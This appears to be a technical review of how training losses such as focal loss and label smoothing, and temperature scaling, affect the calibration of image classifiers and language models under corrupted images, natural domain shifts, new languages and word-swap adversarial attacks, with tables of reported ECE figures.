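ImageNet-C corrupts the same photographs at five increasing severities, and the change in calibration can be modest. *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020) reports that a 50-layer network trained with cross-entropy had an ECE of 3.9% on clean images and 3.3%, 3.2%, 4.7%, 7.2% and 9.8% at the five severities, while accuracy fell from 78% to 25%. If these gaps are all overconfidence, subtracting 8 points from the network's confidence would clearly help only at the two highest severities. The ECE of a 200-layer network stayed between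 3.6% and 5.2% throughout, which leaves even less to correct.

Networks trained on CIFAR are more overconfident. In *MaxEnt Loss*, Neo, Winkler and Chen (2024) compared several losses on corrupted images and on three natural shifts: tissue slides from new hospitals (Camelyon17), wildlife cameras in new places (iWildCam), and satellite images from new places and times (FMoW). Their own loss adds constraints to focal loss. It numbers the classes and penalises predictions whose average class number differs from the average in the training data and from the number of the correct class. The numbering is arbitrary for unordered classes such as "cat" and "lorry", so it is unclear why these constraints should help. The table gives ECE without recalibration, averaged over three runs.

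| Test images | Cross-entropy | Focal loss | Inverse focal loss | MaxEnt, mean constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 14.5 | 9.3 | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 10.2 | 8.8 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet-C | 15.7 | 13.9 | 16.3 | 10.2 |
| Camelyon17 | 15.5 | 12.4 | 14.2 | 12.3 |
| iWildCam | 30.6 | 20.8 | 29.9 | 20.0 |
| FMoW | 39.8 | 33.1 | 15.7 | 5.6 |

Focal loss had a lower ECE than cross-entropy on all six sets, although the difference on Camelyon17 is small compared with the variation between runs. Most of the losses had an ECE of 5% or below on clean CIFAR images, and the differences between them grew with the severity of the corruption. Inverse focal loss, which raises confidence, was worse calibrated than cross-entropy on all three corrupted sets, as expected from the arithmetic. On FMoW, however, its ECE was less than half that of cross-entropy at the same accuracy. Raising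 confidence should have made the overconfidence there worse, so something else must have lowered the ECE.

Neo and colleagues did not recalibrate the cross-entropy networks, so their table does not compare focal loss with temperature-scaled cross-entropy. They applied temperature scaling to their own loss, but considered only temperatures from 1.25 to 2, all of which lower confidence. Scaling cut the ECE of the mean-constraint version from 8.7% to 6.9% on CIFAR-10-C and from 20.0% to 8.2% on iWildCam. On CIFAR-100-C it raised ECE from 6.3% to 11.1%, presumably because it lowered confidence too far.

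*Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (Horowitz and Gal, 2026) chose the strength of every loss by its cross-entropy on clean held-out data. On CIFAR-10-C, a 50-layer network had an ECE of 15.9% with cross-entropy, 13.8% with label smoothing and 8.9% with focal loss. On clean images, measured with equal-sized groups, the ECE was 2.5% with cross-entropy, 3.9% with label smoothing and 0.9% with focal loss. As expected, label smoothing improved calibration only on the corrupted images. Focal loss improved it on both because the cross-entropy network was overconfident on clean images too.

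### The comparison with temperature scaling

In *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured ECE on corrupted and naturally shifted images before and after temperature scaling. The figures for corrupted images are averages over 15 corruptions and five severities.

| Test images and network | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing, α = 0.05 | FLSD-53 |
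|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, ResNet-50 | 22.60 → 15.20 | 13.68 → 15.19 | 14.65 → 13.86 |
| CIFAR-10-C, DenseNet-121 | 23.51 → 17.16 | 16.42 → 18.36 | 13.58 → 14.99 |
| CIFAR-100-C, ResNet-50 | 38.29 → 14.11 | 11.05 → 10.72 | 20.63 → 13.27 |
| CIFAR-100-C, DenseNet-121 | 41.21 → 13.31 | 19.47 → 16.20 | 13.74 → 10.04 |
| Tiny-ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 | 35.52 → 14.25 | 13.95 → 15.06 | 17.13 → 26.40 |
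| Tiny-ImageNet-C, DenseNet-121 | 25.83 → 36.23 | 16.11 → 16.11 | 15.35 → 47.58 |
| Camelyon17, DenseNet-121 | 12.23 → 6.18 | 8.26 → 7.55 | 6.33 → 3.67 |
| iWildCam, ResNet-50 | 14.99 → 3.61 | 8.60 → 5.98 | 7.82 → 7.69 |
| FMoW, DenseNet-121 | 41.94 → 5.70 | 33.64 → 6.91 | 28.72 → 4.09 |

Before scaling, label smoothing and FLSD-53 had a lower ECE than cross-entropy in every row, often by 10 points or more. The reduction was larger on corrupted images than on clean ones, as one would expect from smaller logits. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, FLSD-53 reduced ECE by about 3 points on clean images and 8 on corrupted ones.

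Temperature scaling removed most of the advantage. After scaling, label smoothing was clearly better calibrated than cross-entropy in only two of the nine rows and was worse on all three natural shifts. FLSD-53 did better than label smoothing. It beat cross-entropy in six rows, including all four for CIFAR, but was worse on iWildCam and much worse on Tiny-ImageNet-C.

Tiny-ImageNet-C also shows that fitting a temperature on clean images can worsen calibration on corrupted ones. With DenseNet-121, scaling raised the ECE of FLSD-53 from 15% to 48%. The network classified only 22% of the corrupted images correctly, so its average confidence after scaling must have been close to 70%. The fit on clean images had evidently raised its confidence, removing the underconfidence that helped on corrupted images. Hekler and colleagues saw a smaller version of this effect with newer ImageNet classifiers.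 Scaling also worsened the calibration of DenseNet-121 trained with cross-entropy, so the risk comes from underconfidence on clean data, whichever loss produced it.

Without recalibration, the less confident losses compared better with recalibrated cross-entropy on corrupted images than on natural shifts. On the corrupted images, label smoothing had a lower ECE than recalibrated cross-entropy in five of six rows, though usually by less than 4 points. FLSD-53 had a clearly lower ECE in two rows, a clearly higher one in two, and was within about half a point in the other two. On all three natural shifts, recalibrated cross-entropy had a lower ECE than both. The difference was small for FLSD-53 on Camelyon17 but very large for both losses on FMoW, where ECE was 5.7% for recalibrated cross-entropy, 33.6% for label smoothing and 28.7% for FLSD-53.

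Results on those natural shifts may overstate how well temperature scaling works. According to Neo and colleagues, the validation images supplied with the same three benchmarks come from new sources, as the test images do. If Zhang and colleagues fitted the temperature on those validation images, it already reflected a shift, an advantage that a user with only clean data would lack. That would help explain why scaling worked so much better on FMoW than on corrupted photographs.

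Their experiment on Office-Home avoids some of this doubt. The dataset shows 65 kinds of household and office object in four styles: artworks, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs. They trained on three styles and tested on the fourth, holding out each style in turn. Scaling reduced average ECE on the unseen style from 36.5% to 15.1% with cross-entropy, and from 22.9% to 17.0% with FLSD-53. FLSD-53 therefore lost its advantage after scaling, and both losses remained far above the 3% that scaling achieved on the training styles.

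### When the correction is too strong

A loss that lowers confidence by the right amount for one shift can lower it too much for another. Han, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Learning*, compared losses on Camelyon17 images from a hospital not seen in training and on ImageNet photographs with the background swapped or removed, or the main object cut out. They trained each network twice, once with standard augmentation (random crops and flips) and once with much stronger distortions. They chose the strength of each loss for accuracy, not calibration. The table gives ECE without recalibration.

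| Test images and augmentation | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Entropy penalty | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, standard | 8.73 | 13.21 | 11.44 | 3.45 |
| Camelyon17, strong | 4.60 | 18.69 | 9.91 | 12.91 |
| Altered ImageNet, standard | 6.32 | 9.87 | 11.20 | 2.08 |
| Altered ImageNet, strong | 4.61 | 4.21 | 9.40 | 4.04 |

Focal loss had by far the lowest ECE of the four on both datasets with standard augmentation, but on Camelyon17 with strong augmentation its ECE was nearly three times that of cross-entropy. Strong augmentation had raised focal loss's accuracy at the new hospital from 87% to 92%, leaving little overconfidence to correct. Label smoothing overcorrected even more. Its accuracy was 92.5%, so overconfidence can explain at most 7.5 points of its 18.7-point ECE, and the rest must be underconfidence.

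The entropy penalty's results are harder to explain. It had a higher ECE than cross-entropy in all four rows. On Camelyon17 with standard augmentation, its test cross-entropy was 0.64, compared with 0.44 for ordinary training at similar accuracy. A two-class network that is right 85% of the time and underconfident by 11 points on every image would score only about 0.46, so the penalised network must have made many mistakes with high confidence, which a penalty on confidence should discourage. Choosing β for accuracy may have left the penalty too weak to restrain confidence, but that would not explain why the network did worse than one without it. These results, and the inconsistent ones that Roschewitz and colleagues found for the penalty alone, give little support for using it by itself.

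Han and colleagues propose lowering confidence only where predictions are likely to be wrong. In each training batch, their method pulls predictions for the highest-loss examples towards equal probabilities and uses ordinary cross-entropy for the rest. This gave a lower ECE than cross-entropy in all four settings, including 2.3% on Camelyon17 with strong augmentation. Accuracy was also higher, slightly in some settings and clearly in others. There is no comparison after temperature scaling, so it's unclear how much of the improvement in ECE a better choice of T would have matched.

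### Do corruptions and natural shifts agree?

Focal loss and label smoothing have mostly similar effects on calibration for corrupted and naturally shifted images. Without recalibration, both losses usually reduce ECE on both kinds of images, except when the correction is too strong. After recalibration on clean data, label smoothing has no reliable advantage on either kind.

Focal loss may keep a small advantage on corrupted CIFAR images after recalibration. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, recalibrated FLSD-53 was ahead of recalibrated cross-entropy by about 1 to 3 points in all four CIFAR comparisons. Lower confidence alone can't explain this, since each network had its own fitted temperature. Focal loss could be producing somewhat better features, as Mukhoti and colleagues had hoped when they used noisy CIFAR-10 photographs to test detection. But the advantage reversed on Tiny-ImageNet-C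 and Office-Home, and the eight natural shifts studied by Roschewitz and colleagues showed no consistent benefit.

Results on corruption benchmarks are a much poorer guide to calibration under other shifts for methods that change the training images. AugMix trains on mixtures of distorted copies of each photograph. On CIFAR-10-C with DenseNet-121, it raised accuracy from 74% to 82%, and its recalibrated ECE was 8.5%, half that of cross-entropy. On Camelyon17, it lowered accuracy from 87% to 71%, and its recalibrated ECE was 8.2%, against 6.2% for cross-entropy. AugMix's distortions are much more similar to the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C than to the differences in staining between hospitals in Camelyon17.

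Pretraining reduced calibration error on corrupted images by more than any of the losses did. On CIFAR-10-C, Zhang and colleagues measured an ECE of 5.5% for a small vision transformer that they fine-tuned from ImageNet weights with plain cross-entropy. Their ResNet-50, trained from random weights, had an ECE of 22.6% with cross-entropy and 14.7% with FLSD-53. Dual focal loss, a variant that also accounts for the strongest rival class, cut the transformer's ECE to 2.6% without worsening calibration on clean images. On Camelyon17, replacing cross-entropy with dual focal loss lowered ECE at the new hospital from 16.3% to 9.2%, but it also lowered accuracy there by 9 points. On the validation images, it raised ECE from 6.7% to 10.9%.

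## Whether calibration holds for text models in new domains

Pretraining, which greatly improved calibration on corrupted images, is standard for modern text classifiers. A developer takes a language model already trained on a large body of text and fine-tunes it by training it further on labelled examples of one task. The new domains here are writing from other sources, without the typos of noisy text or the deliberate word changes of adversarial text.

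In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) fine-tuned the pretrained models BERT and RoBERTa on three tasks, then tested them on data like the training data and on a harder dataset from a new domain. The first task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 91% on SNLI, the training domain, to 79% on MNLI, which covers several kinds of writing. The second task is to judge whether two texts mean the same, and accuracy fell from 91% on questions from the website Quora, the training domain, to 87% on tweets. The third is to pick the most plausible of four continuations of a situation. Accuracy fell from 82% on SWAG, the training domain, to 42% on HellaSWAG, whose examples exploit statistical biases in pretrained models.

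Desai and Durrett trained every model five times with cross-entropy and five times with label smoothing. Their α of 0.1 gives the correct class a target probability of 0.9. The original definition of label smoothing would need an α of 0.2 for two classes, 0.15 for three and 0.13 for four to give the same target. The table gives ECE in percent before and after temperature scaling, with T fitted on the training domain.

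| Test set | BERT, cross-entropy | BERT, smoothing | RoBERTa, cross-entropy | RoBERTa, smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (clean) | 2.54 → 1.14 | 7.12 → 8.37 | 1.93 → 0.84 | 6.38 → 8.70 |
| MNLI (new) | 7.03 → 3.61 | 3.74 → 4.05 | 3.62 → 1.46 | 4.50 → 5.93 |
| Quora (clean) | 2.71 → 0.97 | 6.33 → 8.16 | 2.33 → 0.88 | 6.11 → 8.69 |
| Twitter (new) | 8.51 → 7.15 | 6.30 → 5.78 | 9.55 → 7.86 | 8.91 → 5.31 |
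| SWAG (clean) | 2.49 → 0.85 | 10.01 → 10.89 | 1.76 → 0.76 | 8.81 → 11.40 |
| HellaSWAG (new) | 12.62 → 12.83 | 5.73 → 5.34 | 11.93 → 11.22 | 2.14 → 2.23 |

Before scaling, smoothing raised ECE in all six comparisons on clean data and lowered it in five of the six on new domains.

### One underconfidence, two effects

Most of this pattern follows if smoothing lowers confidence by about the same amount everywhere. RoBERTa trained with cross-entropy was overconfident by about 1.8 points on SWAG. With smoothing it was underconfident by about 8.8, so if accuracy stayed the same, smoothing lowered its average confidence by about 10.6 points. On HellaSWAG the cross-entropy model was overconfident by 11.9 points. Subtracting 10.6 leaves 1.3, close to the 2.1 points Desai and Durrett measured with smoothing.

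The same arithmetic explains why smoothing worsened RoBERTa's calibration on MNLI. Smoothing lowered confidence by 8.3 points on SNLI, but the ordinary model was overconfident by only 3.6 points on MNLI. The difference predicts 4.7 points of underconfidence, and the measured ECE was 4.5%.

The drop on clean data is also about as large as the loss should produce. For RoBERTa, these values of α imply drops of 9.0 points on SNLI, 8.7 on Quora and 7.9 on SWAG. The measured drops were 8.3, 8.4 and 10.6.

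Subtraction predicts the Twitter results less well. It gives an ECE of about 1% or less for both models, but the measured ECE was 6.3% for BERT and 8.9% for RoBERTa. Either smoothing lowered confidence less on tweets, or the smoothed models were overconfident in some confidence groups and underconfident in others, so the errors cancelled in the average but not in the ECE.

A higher temperature could also have improved calibration on new domains while worsening it on clean data. For ordinary RoBERTa, the best temperature was 1.10 on SWAG but 2.77 on HellaSWAG.

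The large gain on HellaSWAG also depends on which examples Desai and Durrett used. They split the available questions into development and test halves. Ordinary BERT had an ECE of 2.2% on the development half and 12.6% on the test half, and ordinary RoBERTa had 5.7% and 11.9%. RoBERTa's accuracy was 59% on the development half and 42% on the test half. Smoothing could not have reduced ECE nearly as much on the development half, where the models were much less overconfident.

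### A temperature that made calibration worse

Temperature scaling raised the ECE of the smoothed models on clean data in all six cases, by 0.9 to 2.6 points. This should not happen, because the search for T included T = 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. According to the paper's appendix, Desai and Durrett compared the calibration error at every T from 0.01 to 5 in steps of 0.01, so the T they chose should have done no worse than T = 1 on the held-out data. The clean test sets contain roughly 5,000 to 20,000 examples, too many for chance to explain a consistent rise of this size.

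The fitted temperatures probably lowered the smoothed models' confidence further. Scaling raised their ECE on clean data and on MNLI, where they were already underconfident, and lowered it on Twitter, where ordinary training left both models clearly overconfident. Scaling could have this effect if the temperature search used smoothed labels instead of true ones. A network that has overfitted smoothed labels needs a temperature above 1 to match them on new examples, even though it is already underconfident about the true answers. Desai and Durrett list temperatures only for the models without smoothing, so this explanation is a guess.

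A well-fitted T would have been below 1 and would probably have removed much of the smoothed models' advantage on HellaSWAG. The scaled figures for the smoothed models therefore do not show whether smoothing still helps after recalibration.

A safer comparison is between smoothing without scaling and cross-entropy with scaling. Smoothing had lower ECE on HellaSWAG with both models and on Twitter with BERT. Scaled cross-entropy had lower ECE on Twitter with RoBERTa and on MNLI with both models, though the MNLI difference with BERT was only 0.1 points. Smoothing had a large advantage only on HellaSWAG, where accuracy had collapsed.

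Pretraining improved calibration in two new domains, MNLI and HellaSWAG, without any special loss. ESIM, an older model without pretraining, had an ECE of 12.8% on MNLI and 19.6% on HellaSWAG, compared with 3.6% and 11.9% for RoBERTa. On Twitter, however, ESIM was slightly better calibrated than RoBERTa.

### Focal loss and the entropy penalty on text

For text, Mukhoti and colleagues tested focal loss only on clean data. On SST, a dataset of film reviews, focal loss with a fixed γ of 3 had an ECE of 16.1%, compared with 7.4% for cross-entropy. The best temperature for the focal-loss network was 0.5, so it was strongly underconfident. Its accuracy was 87.8%, slightly higher than with cross-entropy, and an ECE of 16.1% means that its average confidence was only about 72%.

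Komisarenko and Kull's rule for two classes accounts for this. At γ = 3, focal loss shrinks the logits by an amount that a temperature of about 0.27 would undo. The cross-entropy network on SST needed a temperature of 1.8 to correct for its overfitting. If the focal-loss network overfits equally, it should need the product of these temperatures, 0.49, which is almost exactly the fitted value. Focal loss had less overconfidence to cancel on SST than on the image tasks.

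The close match may be partly due to luck. FLSD-53 is nearly the same loss as γ = 3, yet it had an ECE of 9.2% and a best T of 0.7, so results on this small dataset evidently vary between training runs.

On the newsgroup posts, focal loss with γ = 3 left the network overconfident, with a best temperature (T) of 1.5. This γ was therefore too weak for the newsgroup task, although it was too strong for the other text task. Focal loss also misclassified 29.3% of the newsgroup posts, compared with 26.7% for cross-entropy and 26.0% for label smoothing.

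Kim and colleagues compared the entropy penalty and label smoothing by fine-tuning RoBERTa on SST2 (film reviews), 20 Newsgroups and TREC (questions in six categories). The table gives ECE in percent, averaged over five runs, after training on a tenth of the data and on all of it.

| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Entropy penalty | Label smoothing | Brier score as the loss | Brier score and entropy penalty |
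|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 4.08 / 2.41 | 4.05 / 2.44 | 3.37 / 2.06 | 2.69 / 1.80 | 2.48 / 1.35 |
| SST2 | 7.42 / 4.13 | 6.62 / 4.05 | 6.03 / 3.75 | 7.15 / 2.95 | 5.68 / 3.21 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 11.37 / 9.51 | 11.21 / 9.41 | 11.36 / 9.81 | 7.21 / 7.06 | 6.62 / 6.75 |

Adding an entropy penalty to cross-entropy changed little in Kim and colleagues' experiment because they set the penalty's weight, β, to only 0.001. At that weight, the ideal gap between the correct logit and the others is about 1,000, which is too large to constrain the logits in practice. They chose such a small β because 0.1 lowered accuracy. Their experiment therefore doesn't show how a stronger penalty would affect calibration.

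The same β has more influence when used with the Brier score, whose gradient shrinks much faster on examples the network has learned. With two classes, the two gradients balance at a probability of about 99.8%. This still limits confidence only very slightly, so part of the improvement in the last column may be variation between runs.

Label smoothing mostly improved calibration here but worsened it on Desai and Durrett's clean data. The difference is probably due to the amount of overfitting. Kim and colleagues trained for ten passes on fewer than 10,000 examples, and their ordinary models had an ECE of up to 11%. Desai and Durrett trained for at most three passes on between 74,000 and 549,000 examples, which left ordinary BERT and RoBERTa with an ECE below 3%, so smoothing had little to correct.

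Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they tested calibration only on clean data. The main evidence for focal loss on text from new domains is still Xie and colleagues' experiment with Llama3-8B, which had no recalibrated baseline.

### Calibration lost in instruction tuning

A large language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), so it is a classifier whose classes are the tokens in its vocabulary. Developers usually also apply instruction tuning, which trains the model on requests paired with good responses. Lu, Huang and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, used MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, to compare several openly available models before and after instruction tuning. The tuning made the models overconfident, whichever instruction data their developers had used.

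To see whether smoothing prevents this, Lu and colleagues tuned three models themselves, with cross-entropy and with label smoothing at α = 0.1. They smoothed the target for each token of the response over the whole vocabulary. They measured calibration on MMLU, HellaSwag and the ARC-Easy science questions, showing the model five example questions each time. The table gives ECE in percent without and with smoothing.

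| Instruction data and model | MMLU | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, Mistral-7B | 13.4 → 9.4 | 12.7 → 8.7 | 9.9 → 7.1 |
| Alpaca, Llama3-8B | 11.3 → 7.3 | 16.2 → 8.7 | 7.0 → 3.7 |
| Alpaca, Gemma2-2B | 34.3 → 12.5 | 12.7 → 8.7 | 13.1 → 6.9 |
| Tulu3, Mistral-7B | 9.6 → 2.8 | 4.4 → 2.1 | 7.8 → 3.0 |
| Tulu3, Llama3-8B | 5.0 → 1.2 | 4.9 → 2.5 | 5.8 → 3.5 |
| Tulu3, Gemma2-2B | 34.1 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 4.1 | 8.6 → 2.9 |
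| OpenHermes, Mistral-7B | 7.1 → 1.4 | 4.1 → 2.1 | 6.6 → 3.6 |
| OpenHermes, Llama3-8B | 3.8 → 1.6 | 6.3 → 3.8 | 6.5 → 4.1 |
| OpenHermes, Gemma2-2B | 35.3 → 1.6 | 12.5 → 7.7 | 13.1 → 3.8 |

Label smoothing lowered ECE in every comparison, often by half or more, and changed accuracy by about one point at most. After tuning on Alpaca, Mistral-7B and Gemma2-2B have identical accuracy and calibration figures on HellaSwag, which looks like a copying error.

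Lu and colleagues treat all three benchmarks as unfamiliar because none of them comes from the instruction data. In that sense, every result in the table is a test under shift. But they did not measure calibration on held-out instructions, so there is no result on familiar data for comparison, and the pretraining data may have included similar exam questions. The experiment shows that smoothing prevents much of the overconfidence that instruction tuning causes on other tasks. It does not show that smoothing does so better than a fitted temperature, because they did not recalibrate the ordinary models.

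Their theoretical explanation is less convincing. It relies on an earlier result that puts an upper limit on the error in a new domain. The limit rises as the model's features become more redundant, and fine-tuning is known to make features less diverse. They argue that smoothing keeps the features diverse, but they do not measure this. The earlier result also assumes that every pair of features follows a two-dimensional normal distribution, and the limit can rise without the error rising. Müller and colleagues saw tighter clusters under smoothing, which makes a general gain in diversity doubtful.

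### Why smoothing helps some models less

Lu and colleagues found that label smoothing clearly improved calibration in a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, but helped much less in models with 3 billion and 1 billion. They attribute the weaker effect in the smaller models to a combination of large vocabularies and small hidden sizes. The hidden size, D, is how many numbers the model uses to represent the text before its last layer turns them into logits.

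Their argument starts from a limit on the logits. If neither the features nor the last layer's weights can exceed a certain size, the overall size of the logits can be at most ρ√D, where ρ combines the two limits. The most concentrated prediction possible gives one token a high logit and all the others the same low one. For a large vocabulary of V tokens, the gap between them is then about ρ√D, and the highest possible probability is about

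1 / (1 + (V − 1) e^(−ρ√D))

If ρ is 0.25, the vocabulary has 256,000 tokens and the hidden size is 2,304, the gap is at most 12 and the model can assign at most 39% probability to any token. With a hidden size of 4,096, the gap can reach 16 and the limit rises to 97%. Reducing the vocabulary to 32,000 tokens raises the smaller model's limit to 84%. If a model cannot become very confident, smoothing has little overconfidence to remove.

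This account of real models has two weaknesses. First, training can enlarge the weights and features, so ρ need not be the same for small and large models. Second, the limit applies to probabilities over the whole vocabulary, while a multiple-choice test usually compares only the options. In the example with a limit of 39%, the favoured option would be e^12, or about 160,000, times as likely as each of the other three, so the model's confidence would be almost 100% after rescaling over the four options.

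Gemma2-2B fits the theory poorly. It has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and a hidden size of 2,304, yet smoothing helped it more than it helped any other model, cutting its ECE on MMLU from 34% to 2% after tuning on Tulu3. Lu and colleagues attribute this to Gemma2's soft-capping, a function that flattens large logits, which they argue lets small models become overconfident. But flattening can only shrink logits, which should make a model less confident. A simpler explanation is that Gemma2-2B, whatever the cause, was by far the most overconfident of the three models on MMLU and so had the most room to improve.

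### The memory cost

Label smoothing adds almost no computational overhead for an image classifier with ten classes, but it adds a lot for a text model with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. For a text of 8,192 tokens, the logits form a table with about two billion entries. With one-hot labels, the loss at each position needs only the correct token's logit and the log of the summed exponentials over the vocabulary, so fast implementations never store the full table. Smoothing also needs the plain sum of all the logits, which those implementations do not compute.

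Lu and colleagues wrote a GPU program that computes the logits in small blocks. For each block, it updates running values for the correct token's logit, the sum of the logits and the log of the summed exponentials, then discards the block. In their test, computing the smoothed loss and its gradients took 1.2 gigabytes of memory and 73 milliseconds, compared with 28 gigabytes and 105 milliseconds for the standard PyTorch code and 16 gigabytes and 62 milliseconds for a compiled version of that code. With the right software, smoothing therefore adds almost no memory or time, though fitting a temperature requires no change to training.

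### New languages

Testing in other languages gives a clearer shift because the questions stay the same. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, tuned three models on instructions in widely used languages and tested them on translated exam questions. GlobalMMLU covers 42 languages with four options per question, and MMLU-ProX covers 29 languages with up to ten. They calculated confidence by taking the model's probability for each option and rescaling these probabilities to add up to one. The table gives average ECE in percent for the pretrained model, the model tuned without label smoothing, and the model tuned with label smoothing of 0.1.

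| Model and instruction data | GlobalMMLU, pretrained | GlobalMMLU, tuned | MMLU-ProX, pretrained | MMLU-ProX, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, OpenHermes | 5.1 | 31.7 → 4.4 | 4.0 | 17.1 → 8.7 |
| Gemma2-2B, Tulu3 | 5.1 | 18.5 → 4.3 | 4.0 | 10.0 → 5.9 |
| Mistral-7B, OpenHermes | 4.1 | 5.3 → 4.3 | 15.0 | 13.2 → 11.3 |
| Mistral-7B, Tulu3 | 4.1 | 6.6 → 4.6 | 15.0 | 12.9 → 10.7 |
| Llama3.1-8B, OpenHermes | 2.3 | 7.1 → 3.2 | 14.3 | 15.9 → 15.3 |
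| Llama3.1-8B, Tulu3 | 2.3 | 7.3 → 3.8 | 14.3 | 16.3 → 14.8 |

On GlobalMMLU, smoothing kept ECE between 3% and 5%, close to that of the pretrained models. Tuning raised the models' confidence on questions in Yoruba, a West African language that does not appear in the instruction data, without raising their accuracy. Smoothing prevented much of the rise in confidence.

The results on MMLU-ProX are weaker. Smoothing reduced ECE in every case, but Mistral and Llama remained at 11% to 15%. Mistral's average ECE on this benchmark was lower after instruction tuning than before, although Huang and colleagues conclude that tuning worsens calibration in all languages. The pretrained versions of Mistral and Llama were already poorly calibrated on MMLU-ProX, so preventing instruction tuning from worsening calibration could not make them reliable.

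### Against temperature scaling in new domains

None of these results for large language models includes a recalibrated baseline. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) includes one for models that have also gone through preference tuning, which trains a model on human judgements of which answer is better. The paper calibrated two such models with questions from three datasets and tested them on those datasets and on ARC-Challenge. The table gives ECE in percent.

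| Model and test questions | Preference-tuned model | Label smoothing | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B, clean | 19.5 | 19.0 | 11.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B, ARC-Challenge | 12.1 | 10.1 | 6.8 |
| Vicuna-7B, clean | 14.2 | 12.2 | 6.0 |
| Vicuna-7B, ARC-Challenge | 8.5 | 8.2 | 2.2 |

Temperature scaling clearly beat label smoothing in all four comparisons. However, the new domain was easier than the old one. Llama's accuracy was 62% on the clean questions and 78% on ARC-Challenge. The test therefore provides little evidence about the usual risk, which is that accuracy falls but confidence doesn't.

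In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result when they applied the losses more selectively. To find out which training examples make a fine-tuned language model overconfident, they first sorted questions from OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, by whether Llama3-8B could already answer them. They then fine-tuned the model on six equal-sized mixtures of known and unknown questions. Calibration tended to get worse as the share of known questions rose, on OpenBookQA and two other sets. When all the questions were known, accuracy stopped improving after about 200 training steps, but confidence kept rising. With unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together.

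Removing a quarter of the known questions improved calibration on ARC-Challenge but worsened it on OpenBookQA. Wang, Shi and colleagues instead penalize confidence only on known examples. During training, they treat an example as known if its cross-entropy is below a threshold. They regularly reset the threshold to the value that best separates the questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong in a sample of the training set. Applying the penalty to every example lowered accuracy because it also slowed the learning of new material.

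The table gives ECE in percent for Llama3-8B after fine-tuning on OpenBookQA. The last four rows are subject areas from MMLU, and the ensemble averages three fine-tuned models.

| Test questions | Cross-entropy | Temperature scaling | Ensemble | Smoothing, known examples | Entropy penalty, known examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (clean) | 11.2 | 9.9 | 6.0 | 2.5 | 7.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 18.0 | 15.9 | 14.6 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
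| ARC-Easy | 13.5 | 10.4 | 8.9 | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| Business | 18.4 | 16.1 | 14.1 | 9.8 | 3.8 |
| Culture | 17.6 | 16.7 | 15.3 | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| History | 19.2 | 17.4 | 16.0 | 12.1 | 6.3 |
| Psychology | 23.4 | 21.3 | 18.8 | 14.8 | 9.5 |

Both penalties beat temperature scaling on every test, and the entropy penalty did best on five of the six new sets. This is the strongest result for an entropy penalty under shift on either images or text.

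The temperature-scaling baseline is suspiciously weak, though. It lowered ECE on clean questions only from 11.2% to 9.9%, although a temperature fitted on similar questions should remove most of an 11-point average overconfidence. The fit may not have targeted confidence in the answer options. If scaling had lowered confidence by the full 11.2 points everywhere, ECE would have been about 7% on ARC-Challenge, 2% on ARC-Easy, 6% to 8% on business, culture and history, and 12% on psychology. These rough estimates are slightly better than the results with smoothing.

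The entropy penalty did better than these estimates on five of the six new sets, probably because it lowered the model's average confidence by about 17 points. The ordinary model had an accuracy of 85% on clean questions and an average confidence of about 96%. The penalised model's ECE on those questions was 7.3%, which puts its average confidence at about 93% if it was still overconfident, or about 79% if it was underconfident. The lower figure is more likely, because a fall to 93% would be too small to cut the ECE on ARC-Challenge from 18% to 3%. A 17-point drop would overcorrect on OpenBookQA but come close to the right amount on most of the new subjects, as label smoothing did for RoBERTa on SWAG and HellaSWAG.

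## Whether confidence holds on adversarial and noisy inputs

An attacker searches for inputs that a particular model gets wrong, whereas a new domain lowers accuracy without targeting the model. Training with a loss that lowers confidence might make those inputs harder to find, or it might make the model less confident when an attack succeeds. Most studies of attacks report the attacker's success rate, which measures accuracy rather than calibration.

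Attacks also limit how well any model can be calibrated. With two classes, confidence cannot fall below 50%, so if an attacker cuts accuracy to 10%, any model is overconfident by at least 40 percentage points.

### Attacks that swap words

*In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing* (Yang, Dan and colleagues, 2022) fine-tuned BERT and the smaller DistilBERT with cross-entropy and with label smoothing, then attacked them with programs that replace words in a text with near-synonyms until the model's answer changes. Two of the programs, TextFooler and BAE, need only the model's outputs. SemAttack and another attack, added in an appendix, also use the model's gradients to choose their changes.

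They set α to 0.45, several times the usual strength, and found no further gain at higher values. They attacked only texts the model had classified correctly. The table gives the percentage of those texts on which the attack changed BERT's answer, without and with smoothing.

| Dataset | TextFooler | BAE | SemAttack | Added gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 96.4 → 88.9 | 57.1 → 53.4 | 86.4 → 54.1 | 98.4 → 82.9 |
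| Yelp (restaurant reviews) | 99.3 → 92.9 | 55.4 → 45.1 | 93.6 → 36.2 | 99.9 → 87.0 |
| AG News (news topics) | 88.3 → 77.5 | 74.8 → 62.8 | 52.7 → 30.5 | 98.6 → 68.9 |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 96.5 → 96.2 | 75.0 → 74.8 | 99.1 → 91.9 | 96.1 → 86.4 |

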